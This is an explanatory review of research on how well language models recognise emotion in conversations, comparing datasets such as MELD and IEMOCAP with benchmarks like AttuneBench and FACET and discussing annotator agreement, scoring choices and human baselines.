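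Nobody chose joy, surprise or neutral, so the line is not completely open to interpretation. Annotators may agree better on whether a feeling is pleasant than on its name. MELD's sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) had a kappa of 0.91, though annotators only had to judge whether surprised lines were positive or negative, because the emotion label determined the sentiment of all the others. The difference between hurt and irritation still matters to someone replying to Rachel, since hurt calls for comfort and irritation for an apology or a better guess.

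### When any human label counts

Ben Khalifa and colleagues then scored eight LLMs on the relabelled lines using a more lenient rule that accepted any answer matching one of the five labels.

| Dataset | Kappa between annotators | Accuracy of the eight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MELD | 0.43 | 0.79 to 0.93 |
| DailyDialog | 0.29 | 0.81 to 0.97 |
| IEMOCAP | 0.27 | 0.70 to 0.88 |
| EmoryNLP | 0.14 | 0.74 to 0.93 |

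They conclude that many apparent errors reflect real ambiguity. The rule is fairer to a model that calls Rachel angry, but it also makes guessing much easier. A random guess among seven emotions matches a single label 14% of the time. It matches 43% of the time if "sadness", "disgust" and "anger" all count, and 71% if five annotators choose five different labels. The test gets easier as annotators disagree more, which is probably why the models score about as well on EmoryNLP as on MELD here. With a single correct label, they did far worse on EmoryNLP (a weighted F1 of 0.32 to 0.39, against 0.53 to 0.63 on MELD).

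A model could do well under this rule by always giving the same answer. Suppose each of five annotators calls 30% of lines neutral, as in EmoryNLP. If they chose independently, at least one would say "neutral" on 83% of lines. With the weak agreement that a kappa of 0.14 implies, the figure would still be about 74%, which is what the weakest model scored. The models do lean towards safe answers. When they agreed with one another, the shared answer was neutral or a positive emotion 76% to 86% of the time, and they still usually missed fear and disgust.

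The study doesn't give a human baseline, which would help in interpreting the models' scores. The team could have calculated one by leaving out one annotator at a time and counting how often that person's label matched at least one of the others'. The models' 0.79 to 0.93 on MELD would be a good result if people scored 0.90, but a mediocre one if they scored 0.98.

The team's other proposal is harder to exploit. An LLM judge is given the line, the conversation and one emotion at a time, and classifies that emotion as plausible or not. A judge that accepts every emotion does badly, because it also has to reject the ones that no annotator chose. The 70-billion-parameter Llama's judgments had a kappa of 0.49 to 0.67 with the human labels, depending on the dataset, but it still accepted 15% to 24% of the emotions that no annotator had chosen.

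### Earlier turns can help or hurt

Rachel's "Forget it!" means little without Joey's question, but earlier lines do not always help a model name the emotion. In *How to Retrieve Examples in In-context Learning to Improve Conversational Emotion Recognition*, Wang, Feng and Narayanan (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama between 0 and 20 earlier lines and had it choose between happy, sad, neutral and angry. On IEMOCAP, its macro F1 rose from 0.465 with no earlier lines to 0.536 with five and about 0.567 with ten, then levelled off. On MELD and EmoryNLP, the model did best with no earlier lines (0.576 and 0.547), and its score fell to about 0.5 with ten.

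The scoring may explain part of this drop. Wang, Feng and Narayanan counted every answer outside the four emotions as neutral, and they suspect that the model gave more such answers when it had less context. Neutral was the right answer for 57% of their MELD lines and 41% of their EmoryNLP lines, compared with 24% in IEMOCAP, so these answers would have been marked correct more often on MELD and EmoryNLP, the two sitcom datasets.

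The effect also depends on the model. *VowelPrompt* (Wang, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with and without the preceding turns. The scores are weighted F1 out of 100.

| Model | IEMOCAP, line only | IEMOCAP, with context | MELD, line only | MELD, with context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 41.0 | 53.6 | 60.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 40.4 | 49.5 | 48.7 | 42.1 |

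Context helped both models on IEMOCAP. On MELD, it helped the stronger model a little and made the weaker one worse. MELD scenes often have more than two speakers, whose moods change quickly. On at least 38% of the test lines, the speaker's label differs from the one on their previous line, so predicting that a character is still angry will often be wrong. IEMOCAP conversations always have two people, so the model has less to keep track of.

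If the weaker model loses points because it can't follow who said what to whom, its low emotion score partly reflects poor context tracking.

### The transcript leaves out the voice

In one IEMOCAP conversation, a speaker tells a discouraged partner, "You've got to be more positive about things," and urges them to have some faith in themselves. The label is "frustrated", although the text reads like encouragement. The annotators had recordings of the actors, while a text model gets only the words.

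*From Generative to Discriminative* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) compared text and speech models on IEMOCAP with four emotions. Google's Gemma 3, a text model with 27 billion parameters, had a macro F1 of 54.2 out of 100 from accurate transcripts. Audio Flamingo 3, a speech model, reached 76.7 from the sound alone. The team did not train either model further. The gap may slightly overstate the advantage of speech, because Gemma was given each line without the preceding ones, and because IEMOCAP is so old and well known that developers may have trained the speech models on it. Two of the five speech models did worse than Gemma, but the other three beat it by at least 13 points.

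On MELD, the text model scored 47.3 and the best speech model 43.3. Watawana and colleagues take this to mean that MELD's emotion is mostly in the words, which makes sense for a sitcom written for quick laughs. But the gap could also come from faulty audio, since a speech model can't read emotion from a line that is missing from the clip. In their own data, many MELD clips start or stop in the wrong place, some so badly that almost none of the line is audible, and a speech recognition program got about a third of the words wrong.

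Describing the voice in words also helps. The VowelPrompt method of Wang, Hanna and colleagues measures the pitch, loudness and length of each vowel and adds descriptions such as "high pitch" and "low volume" to the transcript. With these descriptions, GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose from 53.6 to 60.7 on IEMOCAP but only from 63.6 to 64.2 on MELD. On IEMOCAP, then, a good part of the apparent weakness in reading emotion comes from missing information about the voice, which a typed chat with an assistant also lacks.

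### What a model learns from a dataset's labels

Two studies of very similar 8-billion-parameter Llama models found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on the labelled lines of one dataset, raises scores greatly. The Llama 3 figures below come from Wang, Hanna and colleagues, and the Llama 3.1 figures come from *In-Context Examples Matter*. All are weighted F1 scores on text that includes earlier turns.

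| Model | IEMOCAP, zero-shot | IEMOCAP, fine-tuned | MELD, zero-shot | MELD, fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | 49.5 | 70.3 | 42.1 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 36.5 | 71.7 | 20.9 | 69.5 |

The two models score close together after fine-tuning, but their zero-shot scores on MELD differ by 21 points. Answering "neutral" to every MELD line would score about 31, so Llama 3.1's zero-shot score of 20.9 probably reflects the prompt or the answer format more than the model's ability to recognize emotion. Fine-tuning partly teaches a model how to answer in the form the test expects. GPT-4o, which needs less training in this, scored 63.6 on MELD zero-shot, about 7 points below the best fine-tuned models.

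Fine-tuning also teaches a model how often the annotators chose each label. On DailyDialog, Pereira and colleagues found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 51, while two large Llama models had 33 and 34 zero-shot, mostly because the Llama models assigned emotions to lines that the annotators had labelled neutral. On MELD, where a smaller share of lines is neutral, RoBERTa scored 47 and the Llama models 44 and 45. DailyDialog's annotators labelled the line "You still have not given me those files I've asked you for" neutral. A version of RoBERTa that Pereira and colleagues had adjusted to favour emotions labelled it anger, as many office workers would. A fine-tuned model learns that the annotators reserve "anger" for stronger cases, which improves its score without making it any better at noticing annoyance.

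Pereira and colleagues asked three experts to choose between the adjusted classifier's answer and the ordinary one's for the 69 DailyDialog lines on which the two disagreed. The experts preferred the adjusted classifier's answer for 59% of the lines, about 41 of the 69. That difference could easily be chance, but it at least suggests that the experts did not share the ordinary classifier's tendency to answer "neutral".

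Wang, Hanna and colleagues trained Llama 3 on either IEMOCAP or MELD and tested it on the other, using several methods. With SpeechCueLLM, which adds a short description of the voice to each line, the IEMOCAP score fell from 53.9 before training to 25.1 after training on MELD. Training on IEMOCAP left the MELD score almost unchanged (42.4 against 42.6). The scores before training come from the paper's main zero-shot results, because its comparison across datasets seems to list them under the wrong dataset. This suggests that fine-tuning did not mainly teach the model to read emotion, since that skill should carry over to other datasets. Part of the drop on IEMOCAP also reflects a labelling habit, because MELD has no label for excitement and a model is unlikely to use a label it has never seen in training. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for reasoning its way to the right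 label, raised the IEMOCAP score to 44.8, still below the original 53.9.

Training and test lines in MELD and EmoryNLP also come from the same show, *Friends*, with the same six main characters. In *Do LLMs Feel?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that reached 72.0 on IEMOCAP and 70.4 on MELD. They found that a newer Qwen model did better than an older one on MELD but worse on IEMOCAP, and they suspect that the newer model may have seen *Friends* scripts, which are easy to find online. A model trained on an episode's script has far more context than the test provides, even if it has never seen the labels.

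*In-Context Examples Matter* reports 92.7 on IEMOCAP for a model trained with five labelled examples in every prompt, and 92.3 when the examples were random. Both figures are about 20 points above the other text models and well above the speech models, even though annotators agreed only moderately on the labels. The paper excludes examples from the same conversation, but it doesn't explain why random examples should help so much. Until someone reproduces the result, a data leak in the set-up seems more likely than a large improvement in reading emotion.

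### How much of the deficit belongs to the models

On MELD and EmoryNLP, the zero-shot models do about as well as one could expect considering how often the annotators agreed. Two MELD annotators with a kappa of 0.43 would choose the same label on about 59% of lines, given how often each label occurs. A person would match the majority label somewhat more often, perhaps two-thirds of the time, because voting removes some individual errors. GPT-4o's weighted F1 was 63.6. On EmoryNLP, two workers agreed on 29% of lines, the zero-shot models scored 32 to 39, and the best fine-tuned models, apart from the outlier, scored about 42. Agreement and weighted F1 are different measures, so this comparison is rough, but the models probably don't do much worse than people on average.

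On IEMOCAP, GPT-4o scored about 18 points below fine-tuned text models. This gap shows that the words carry more information about emotion than GPT-4o used, although part of it comes from the fine-tuned models learning how IEMOCAP's annotators separate, say, frustration from anger. Some of the remaining error comes from emotion expressed in the voice, which the text leaves out. On DailyDialog, the main problem is that LLMs and annotators differ on when a polite exchange counts as emotional, and it isn't obvious that the annotators are right.

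The models' own errors mostly involve rare negative emotions. The models missed fear and disgust even when matching any one annotator's label counted as correct, and Pereira and colleagues point out that overlooking fear or sadness could matter more than other errors in a mental health application. Small models also lose track of group scenes that GPT-4o can follow. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, and none gave people the same transcripts under the same rules, so it isn't possible to say more exactly how much of the error comes from the models.

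Unreliable labels explain less of the error on DialogBench's emotion questions. Its experts agreed with the emotion answer keys far more often than annotators of scripted dialogue agreed with one another, even allowing for the four answer options and the panel vote. DialogBench's emotions were probably easier to identify than Rachel's, but GPT-4 missed a quarter of the English ones.

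## Emotion reported by the users themselves: AttuneBench

The annotators who labelled lines from *Friends* had to guess what a character felt, with no way to check their guesses. LLMs may guess much as these annotators do. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, gave GPT-4 texts that both the writers and outside readers had labelled with emotions. GPT-4's answers were closer to the readers' labels than to the writers'.

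An assistant has to respond to what the user actually feels. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, participants sometimes reported annoyance where outside annotators saw neutrality. A model that reads emotion the way those annotators did would miss the annoyance too.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict users' own accounts of their conversations with LLMs. The benchmark, which Pareto AI and Thoughtful Lab released in May 2026, consists of 200 real conversations. The users labeled their own emotions, what the model did, and which reply they would have preferred. Eleven other models then had to predict these labels.

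### How the participants labelled a conversation

Eleven native English-speaking adults living in the United States took part. Before each conversation, they rated their mood on PANAS, a standard questionnaire that lists 20 words such as "proud", "nervous" and "irritable", each scored from 1 to 7. The software then gave them a random topic from a list of 50, such as debt, sleep or breakups, and connected them to one of eight LLMs without telling them which. They chatted freely for at least five exchanges, and most stopped after five or six.

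*How Well Do LLMs Understand Emotions?*, a web page about the benchmark, quotes a participant with diagnosed anxiety. The participant had read on TikTok that couples who start dating young are more likely to divorce, "and it scared me because that's me and my boyfriend". Participants could tag any message with one or more of the 20 PANAS words and an intensity from 1 to 7. For example, this person could have tagged the message "scared" at 5 and "distressed" at 3.

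After the chat, the participant went back through it turn by turn and did the following:

1. They checked and corrected their emotion tags.
2. They answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the model's reply, for example whether it asked a follow-up question or made a moral judgement. They answered each question twice, once for what the reply did and once for what they would have wanted.
3. The chat model received these wishes and wrote a second reply. The participant then wrote a third, using ideas from the other two without copying them.
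4. They compared the three replies in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

The eleven test models then went through the same conversations without seeing later turns. For the message about divorce, a test model first wrote its own reply, which another LLM graded. The test model then predicted the participant's emotion tags and both answers to each yes-or-no question, and ranked the three replies as it thought the participant would. It did not know who had written each reply.

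### Partial credit for near misses

The first emotion score is an F1 score on exact words. If a model predicts "afraid" and "distressed" for the message about divorce, one of its two predictions is right and it has found one of the two tags, so its F1 is 0.5. "Afraid" doesn't match the tag "scared", although the two words mean the same thing and PANAS includes both.

The second score gives credit for near misses. It places each word on two scales, *valence* (how pleasant the feeling is) and *arousal* (how much energy it involves), using a published lexicon of people's ratings. The similarity of two words is then

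similarity = 1 − (distance between the two words / largest distance between any two of the 20 words).

If "afraid" and "scared" were 0.1 apart and the two most distant words were 2 apart, their similarity would be 0.95, and the model would get almost full credit. Answering "excited" would get it much less credit, because that word has similar arousal but opposite valence.

Partial credit does not make up for words missing from the list. PANAS has no "sad", "angry", "lonely" or "relieved", so a participant who is grieving has to pick a word like "upset". A model could identify the grief correctly and still have to guess which substitute the person chose.

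### The scores

The table shows the lowest and highest averages among the eleven models, over all 200 conversations.

| What the model had to predict | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion tags, exact words (F1) | 0.106 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 0.141 (GPT-5.5) |
| Emotion tags, with partial credit | 0.227 (Mistral Large) | 0.278 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| What the reply did (accuracy) | 0.832 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 0.862 (Mistral Large) |
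| What the participant wanted it to do (accuracy) | 0.767 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 0.827 (Mistral Large) |
| Which reply the participant preferred (accuracy) | 0.450 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 0.646 (Claude Opus 4.7) |

Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 on exact emotion words, and the differences among all eleven were not statistically significant. Mistral Large found the most tagged emotions, but only about a quarter of them.

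Random guessing scores very differently on the emotion and behaviour scales, so the scores of 0.14 for emotion and 0.86 for behaviour don't show that models are six times better at reading what happened than at reading feelings. The AttuneBench *Leaderboard* gives a chance level of about 50% for the yes-or-no questions and the paired comparisons. A model that picks one of 20 emotion words at random, for a turn with one tag, would average an F1 of 0.05.

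Even 50% is probably too low a baseline for the yes-or-no questions. Assistants usually explain things and rarely moralise, so a model could correctly answer many questions about a reply without reading it.

The emotion scores have the opposite problem, because tagging was optional. According to the team's *Analysis* page, participants placed 891 tags in the first five turns of the 200 conversations, so at least 109 of those 1,000 turns had no tag, and more if some turns had several. A model that names an emotion on an untagged turn has no tag to match.

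This may also explain why the partial-credit scores are so low, with no model averaging above 0.278. Many of the unpleasant words on the list should lie fairly close together, so a model that recognised only that the participant felt bad should get a good part of the credit. Untagged turns probably account for some of the shortfall, along with models predicting more emotions than the participant tagged.

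The fairest comparison in the benchmark is between the two answers to the yes-or-no questions, which cover the same behaviours on the same scale. The wording differed slightly, with the test models reading about "the participant's message" in one version and "your message" in the other. All eleven models were better at predicting what a reply did, which is visible in the text, than what the participant wanted, which is in the user's mind. The difference was 3.0 to 7.6 percentage points, much smaller than the headline scores suggest.

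Predicting the preferred reply was harder. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 64.6% of comparisons, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than guessing. For five of the eleven models, rankings were on average weakly and negatively correlated with the participants' rankings. The participants had written one of the three replies themselves and probably liked it best, while a model may rank another LLM's more polished prose higher. If so, the test partly measures how highly a model ranks human writing.

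### Three people try the same task

Lubrano and colleagues also asked three people to make the predictions for seven of the conversations. The table compares their results with the average of the eleven models.

| What they had to predict | The three people | Average model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotion tags, exact words (F1) | 0.168, 0.179, 0.192 | 0.106 to 0.141 for individual models, on all 200 conversations |
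| What the participant wanted (accuracy) | 0.744, 0.802, 0.814 | 0.804 |
| Which reply the participant preferred (accuracy) | 0.500, 0.631, 0.722 | 0.542 |

In the pilot, people who read the same transcripts also missed most of the tagged emotions, and they agreed with one another on only about a fifth to a quarter of their tags. An F1 of 0.14 is therefore not evidence of a weakness specific to models.

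All three people scored higher on emotion than any model, but they were scored on the seven pilot conversations and the models on all 200. The seven were probably easier. At most two of them came from people with a diagnosis, compared with 93 of the 200, and models did much better on conversations with people without one. Seven conversations are also too few to tell whether a lead of a few hundredths is just luck.

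By contrast, when Li and colleagues had social media users label the emotions in their own posts, LLMs matched the labels better than human readers did. The models did better because they named more emotions. They found half of the writers' emotions, while readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29%, and both had a precision of 0.38. Whether models or people are better at recovering a writer's feelings may therefore depend on how much the scoring rewards extra guesses.

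The three human raters also did badly at identifying what the participant had been looking for, such as advice or someone to listen, though people should have had an advantage on this question. They scored 0.07 to 0.19, where chance is 0.175, while the best model scored 0.71 on the full set. Lubrano and colleagues suspect that the raters may have ticked too few options, and scores near or below chance do suggest a problem with how they answered.

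One of the three had been the participant in one of the seven conversations. Some weeks later, they gave the same answers about what they had wanted 80.5% of the time, and rated how well the model's replies had met their needs differently. This is a single case, but it suggests that the models' scores of 77% to 83% on those questions may be close to the highest anyone could reach.

### Participants with a diagnosis

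The models tracked emotion much less accurately for participants who reported a mental health diagnosis, which here includes autism and ADHD as well as anxiety and depression. The partial-credit score averaged 0.202 for participants with a diagnosis and 0.310 for those without, and all eleven models scored lower on the group with a diagnosis. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* calls this worrying because misreading these users could carry the most risk.

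The eleven models all read the same conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be. The comparison is between six people, who contributed 107 conversations, and five people, who contributed 93. Participants contributed between 2 and 50 conversations each, and three of them contributed 128 of the 200. One person with unusual tagging habits could therefore shift a group's average.

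The gap has at least three possible explanations. The models may misread how these people express themselves. The PANAS words may fit their feelings poorly, as Lubrano and colleagues suggest. Or these people may have tagged fewer of their turns, which would lower the score however well a model understood them. Anyone could test the third explanation by counting the tags in each group, since the dataset is public.

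On questions about what the reply did, models were more accurate for participants with anxiety or depression (0.878) than for those without a diagnosis (0.837), so the first group's conversations were not harder to follow in general.

Models also did worse when a participant's mood fell. In the 40 conversations that left people feeling clearly more negative, the partial-credit score was 0.195, against 0.287 where their mood improved. These 40 conversations may overlap with those from participants with a diagnosis. But if the effect is real, models are less good at noticing a user's feelings when the user is getting worse, which is when an assistant most needs to notice them.

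### Later turns

As conversations went on, the models became less accurate at judging what the reply did. Their average accuracy fell from 86.6% in the first third of a conversation to 83.2% in the last. Accuracy declined in all but two of the eleven models, Qwen 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. However, no single model's decline was statistically significant after Lubrano and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

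This may not be a mild version of the losses that Laban and colleagues measured when users revealed their instructions piece by piece. The longest conversation here has eleven turns, and the last third of a typical one is just turns five and six. Conversations with more than six turns also did not have significantly different scores from shorter ones.

The questions may get harder later in the conversation. Some make little sense at the beginning, such as whether the reply repeated earlier advice or corrected an earlier assumption. Participants also labelled every turn in one sitting and may have been less careful by the end.

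Pareto says that emotion tracking did not decline in this way, since the partial-credit score peaked mid-conversation and then returned to about its starting level. The exact-word scores on the team's *Analysis* page look less stable, with ten of the eleven models scoring lower in the last third of the conversation than in the first. Grok 4's score fell from 0.164 to 0.106.

### Giving the model a profile of the user

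Models might do better with more information about the person. In one version of the test, they received the participant's mood ratings from before the conversation and a psychological profile, which included a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and short screening tests for depression, anxiety, autism, ADHD and poor sleep.

This did not reliably help most models. According to the *Analysis* page, the overall score, which combines the emotion measures with the others, rose slightly for six models and fell slightly for five. Claude Opus 4.7 gained the most on preferences, predicting the preferred reply with an accuracy of 0.695, the best result of any model in any version of the test. Its exact emotion score also rose, from 0.140 to 0.194, but it became worse at predicting what participants wanted a reply to do.

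The experiment is too small to rule out a real benefit. It used 25 conversations, and the published changes in the overall score for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the difference between the average on those 25 and the average on all 200, so they include any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Each model scored roughly 8 to 14 points (out of 100) lower on the harder half of the conversations than on the easier half, while the published changes with the profile were only about one point.

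Li and colleagues tried something similar with social media posts. Telling the LLMs the writer's demographic details improved their labels by a small but statistically significant amount. A small effect makes sense in both cases, because knowing that somebody is generally anxious is little help in judging whether a particular message about their boyfriend is anxious, and the message itself is usually better evidence.

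### Are these separate skills?

Lubrano and colleagues' main conclusion is that emotional intelligence in LLMs consists of several largely independent abilities, so a model's rank on one measure is a poor guide to its rank on another. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at picking the preferred reply and the worst at predicting what participants wanted a reply to do. Mistral Large was the best at that prediction and near the middle at picking the preferred reply, and it had the lowest partial-credit score for emotion.

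Across all 2,200 combinations of a model and a conversation, the partial-credit emotion score had a correlation of −0.04 with preference accuracy and 0.11 with accuracy on what participants wanted. The latter two had a correlation of −0.10 with each other.

If this is right, a model that notices the person is scared about divorce may still not give the reply they want, which might be statistics, reassurance, or a question about the relationship. An overall score for emotional intelligence would then be of little use. The eleven models' overall scores range only from 50.1 to 54.3 out of 100, although the models differ a lot on preferences.

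Low correlations can also come from noisy measures. The models barely differ on exact emotion words, so those scores could hardly predict a model's rank on anything else. The three human raters agreed on preferences only slightly better than chance (kappas from −0.02 to 0.23), and a label that other people can't predict is unlikely to correlate with much. Output format may also have affected some rankings. When participants had rated a model's replies poorly, the test models had to identify what felt off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never got this right, and a lack of insight is unlikely to explain that in two strong models.

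All of these results come from eleven Americans, who cannot represent users in general, and 119 of the 200 conversations were with a single chat model, GPT-4o mini. The team also checked whether the rankings held for each participant separately, and an Opus model was best at predicting preferences for seven of the eleven.

The assigned topics may matter too. El-Tawil and colleagues compared the predictions of speech models trained on observers' labels with the speakers' own ratings. For how positive speakers felt, agreement was about 0.3 in general, but 0.6 to 0.8 when the content was personally significant to them. For how energised they felt, it was about zero. People assigned to talk about streaming services for five turns may have weaker feelings that are harder to read than those of people who open a chat because something is bothering them.

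### Filling in the writer's own word

*Fluent but Unfeeling* (Shu, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on emotions that people reported themselves, with far more writers and much simpler labels than AttuneBench. The researchers collected about 33,700 Reddit posts in which people named their feelings in phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. They hid the word and asked 14 language models to fill it in. The hidden words cover 251 emotions, and the posts average 259 words.

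In one post, someone has just got a role in a movie and is scared that the director will find out they can't act. The hidden word is "afraid", so a model that answers "nervous" gets no credit under exact-match scoring.

As in AttuneBench, a second score allows for near misses. Shu and colleagues used crowd workers' judgments to give every emotion word ten yes-or-no values, one for each of eight basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and one each for positive and negative sentiment. A prediction counts as correct if all ten values match those of the writer's word, so "furious" is correct when the writer said "angry".

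GPT-4o did best among the assistant models. Without examples, it produced the writer's exact word 31.3% of the time and a word with the same ten values 38.8% of the time. Random values would match 0.1% of the time. With four similar posts as examples, the two figures rose to 36.4% and 43.6%. Asking models to think step by step made most of them worse and left GPT-4o's results about the same.

More context did not help in this test either. On 1,000 posts, GPT-4o found the exact word 34.8% of the time from an excerpt and 34.6% of the time from the full post, which was about 1,000 words longer on average.

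RoBERTa, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, found the exact word slightly more often, at 31.8%. It was trained to fill in hidden words, which is the same task as this test. The test therefore partly measures how well a model predicts someone's choice of word, which depends on phrasing and habit as well as feeling.

The models overused "anxious", "frustrated", "overwhelmed" and "grateful" where the writers had used plainer words such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired". They also tended to understate strong feelings, for example by answering "angry" for "furious" or "afraid" for "terrified". An assistant that did the same would underestimate how upset someone is.

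Shu and colleagues then checked whether the writers' words were better than GPT-4o's. They took 213 posts for which the writer's word and the one GPT-4o chose when given four similar posts as examples had different values. Three emotion experts chose the word that fitted each post better, without being told which was which. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, found both equally good for 5, and reached no majority on 22. The experts often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.21). They tended to choose GPT-4o's words for being more specific and the writers' words for fitting the rest of the post.

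An expert who reads such a post often finds the model's guess at least as fitting as the writer's own word. A careful reader would therefore accept many of the answers counted as wrong in GPT-4o's 56% error rate on the more lenient score in this version. Shu and colleagues add that people in real life rarely have to infer a feeling from a written account alone, because they can ask.

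## Hidden emotion, signs of crisis and the quality of the reply: FACET

The models in AttuneBench missed most of the emotions that users had tagged, but older models outscored people on psychologists' tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to ChatGPT-4, o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, against 56% for the people in the studies that first validated the tests.

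| Test | What the test-taker chooses | Guessing | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STEM | The most effective of four actions | 25% | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | The best of five answers, usually emotion words | 20% | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | The best of five pairs of emotions | 20% | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Two of four thoughts they would have | 50% | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Which of five things they would do | 20% | 45% | 75% |

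The two largest leads, of 30 points each, come from the GECo tests, which ask people what they would think or do at work. In one item, your boss ignores the big project you have just finished and complains that you neglected your other projects. One option is to think that your boss is always unfair and that you should consider quitting. People who admit they would think this lose points. A model has no work habits to report and can pick the healthy answer, so these two tests partly compare people's habits with a model's knowledge.

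The people tested were also mostly students. When Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests (two of them in short form) to 467 adults recruited online, they averaged 62%, still well below the models. The models probably don't lead mainly because they memorized the tests. The items of three tests are online, but those of GECo Regulation are under copyright, and the models did at least as well on that test as on the others.

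ChatGPT-4 could also write tests of this kind. The same 467 people scored 63% on its new items, close to their score on the originals, but scores on individual tests differed widely (93% against 69% on one, 47% against 68% on another). The models clearly have a lot of information about which situations usually cause which feelings.

### What a vignette gives away

One STEU item reads, in full, "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The test-taker chooses which emotion Alfonso is most likely to feel from joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness, and the correct answer is relief.

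The item provides most of what a listener would have to work out in a conversation. It picks out the one event that matters, mentions that the supervisor was unpleasant, and makes clear that Alfonso feels something. The answer options include the right word but no close alternatives such as contentment. Other tests provide even more clues. GEMOK-Blends describes a racing heart and a wish that the moment would last forever, and the GECo item about the boss states that you are "very irritated".

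The user with the cover letter gives an assistant none of this help. A model first has to notice that an editing request has a feeling behind it, and the right label depends on that user. But the STEU answer key comes from a theory of which situations cause which emotions, so it describes what a typical person would feel. Schlegel and colleagues list the tests' clear structure as a limitation and say that situations that require reading between the lines need more research.

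Models also do well without answer options to choose from. In *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions*, ChatGPT-4 described in its own words how people in short scenes would feel. It scored 97 on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, on which French men average 56 and French women 59. But scores on that scale depend more on using specific and varied emotion words than on guessing correctly, and a language model would be expected to have a large vocabulary.

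### How FACET differs

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, built a harder test called FACET. It has 480 items, each in Chinese and English, and the team tested nine models from 2025 on it. Five tasks have answer keys:

- naming an emotion that a speaker expresses openly (*apparent emotion*)
- naming an emotion that a speaker hides
- predicting how someone will feel in a described situation
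- choosing the best response to a social dilemma
- rating how serious a suicide risk is

The other five tasks ask for a reply to an upset user, and a judge compares the models' replies in pairs.

LLMs wrote the first drafts of the FACET items, which the paper describes as "expert-crafted". OpenAI's o3 wrote a pilot set, which psychologists rewrote into 228 example items. Claude Sonnet 4 then produced more than 800 candidates from these, and the experts filtered, revised and labelled them. The expert panel had seven members, including two psychologists with over 15 years of experience and two licensed psychotherapists. Claude Sonnet 4 was also one of the nine models tested, so its role in writing the items may have helped it a little.

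In the three emotion-naming tasks, a model chooses from 62 labels instead of five, so guessing would score under 2%. The label has to match exactly, and about a third of the items in the apparent and hidden tasks require more than one emotion. Many labels are close in meaning, such as anger, irritability, annoyance, dissatisfaction, resentment, aversion and disgust. The test by Shu and colleagues has a second score that accepts close synonyms, but FACET's published results don't include one.

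The number of labels probably explains much of the difference in scores between FACET and the psychologists' tests. FACET's prediction task resembles the STEU, since in both the model reads about a situation and predicts what the person will feel. The six models in the earlier study scored 72% to 85% on the STEU, while FACET's nine newer models scored 32% to 55% on the English prediction items. The situations also differ, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gap.

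FACET has no human baseline. Lv and colleagues had several annotators agree on the answers, but they don't report how often a person working alone would choose the official label. The rate could be quite low, judging by Zahiri and Choi's crowd workers, who used a list of 37 emotions. FACET's experts were far better qualified, but they also kept items with some misleading information to make the test difficult.

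Some answers are debatable even for experts. In one social dilemma, you are the best man at a wedding and have seen the groom "engaging in promiscuous behavior", but you don't know what the couple has agreed about this. The day before the wedding, the bride asks whether you have noticed anything. The official answer is to advise her to postpone the ceremony if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would instead choose another of the six options, telling her to talk to the groom.

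### From apparent to hidden emotion

Apparent-emotion items are first-person accounts. In one, the speaker has moved to a big city for work and overhears colleagues planning a weekend gathering. The colleagues fall silent when they notice the speaker, who feels like an outsider. The label is loneliness.

A hidden-emotion item is a dialogue whose last line means something other than what it literally says. In one example, Mary finds that her husband has been deleting his messages with an ex-girlfriend. He claims he was only cleaning up his phone. She remarks that he and his ex are chatting so happily and asks whether he would like her to keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction and anger.

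All nine models did worse on hidden emotion than on apparent emotion, in both languages. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | English: apparent | English: hidden | Chinese: apparent | Chinese: hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 66.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 67.3 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.2 | 33.3 | 67.0 | 48.2 |
| Grok 4 | 52.8 | 30.6 | 64.2 | 49.8 |
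| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 60.3 | 38.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 47.5 | 24.7 | 48.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 61.5 | 51.1 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 46.9 | 30.8 | 53.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.3 | 24.2 | 53.6 | 39.2 |

The average fell from 51% to 29% in English and from 60% to 47% in Chinese. Both tasks use the same labels and have almost the same share of mixed emotions, so differences in these don't explain the drop. Lv and colleagues conclude that hidden emotion is a bottleneck for every model.

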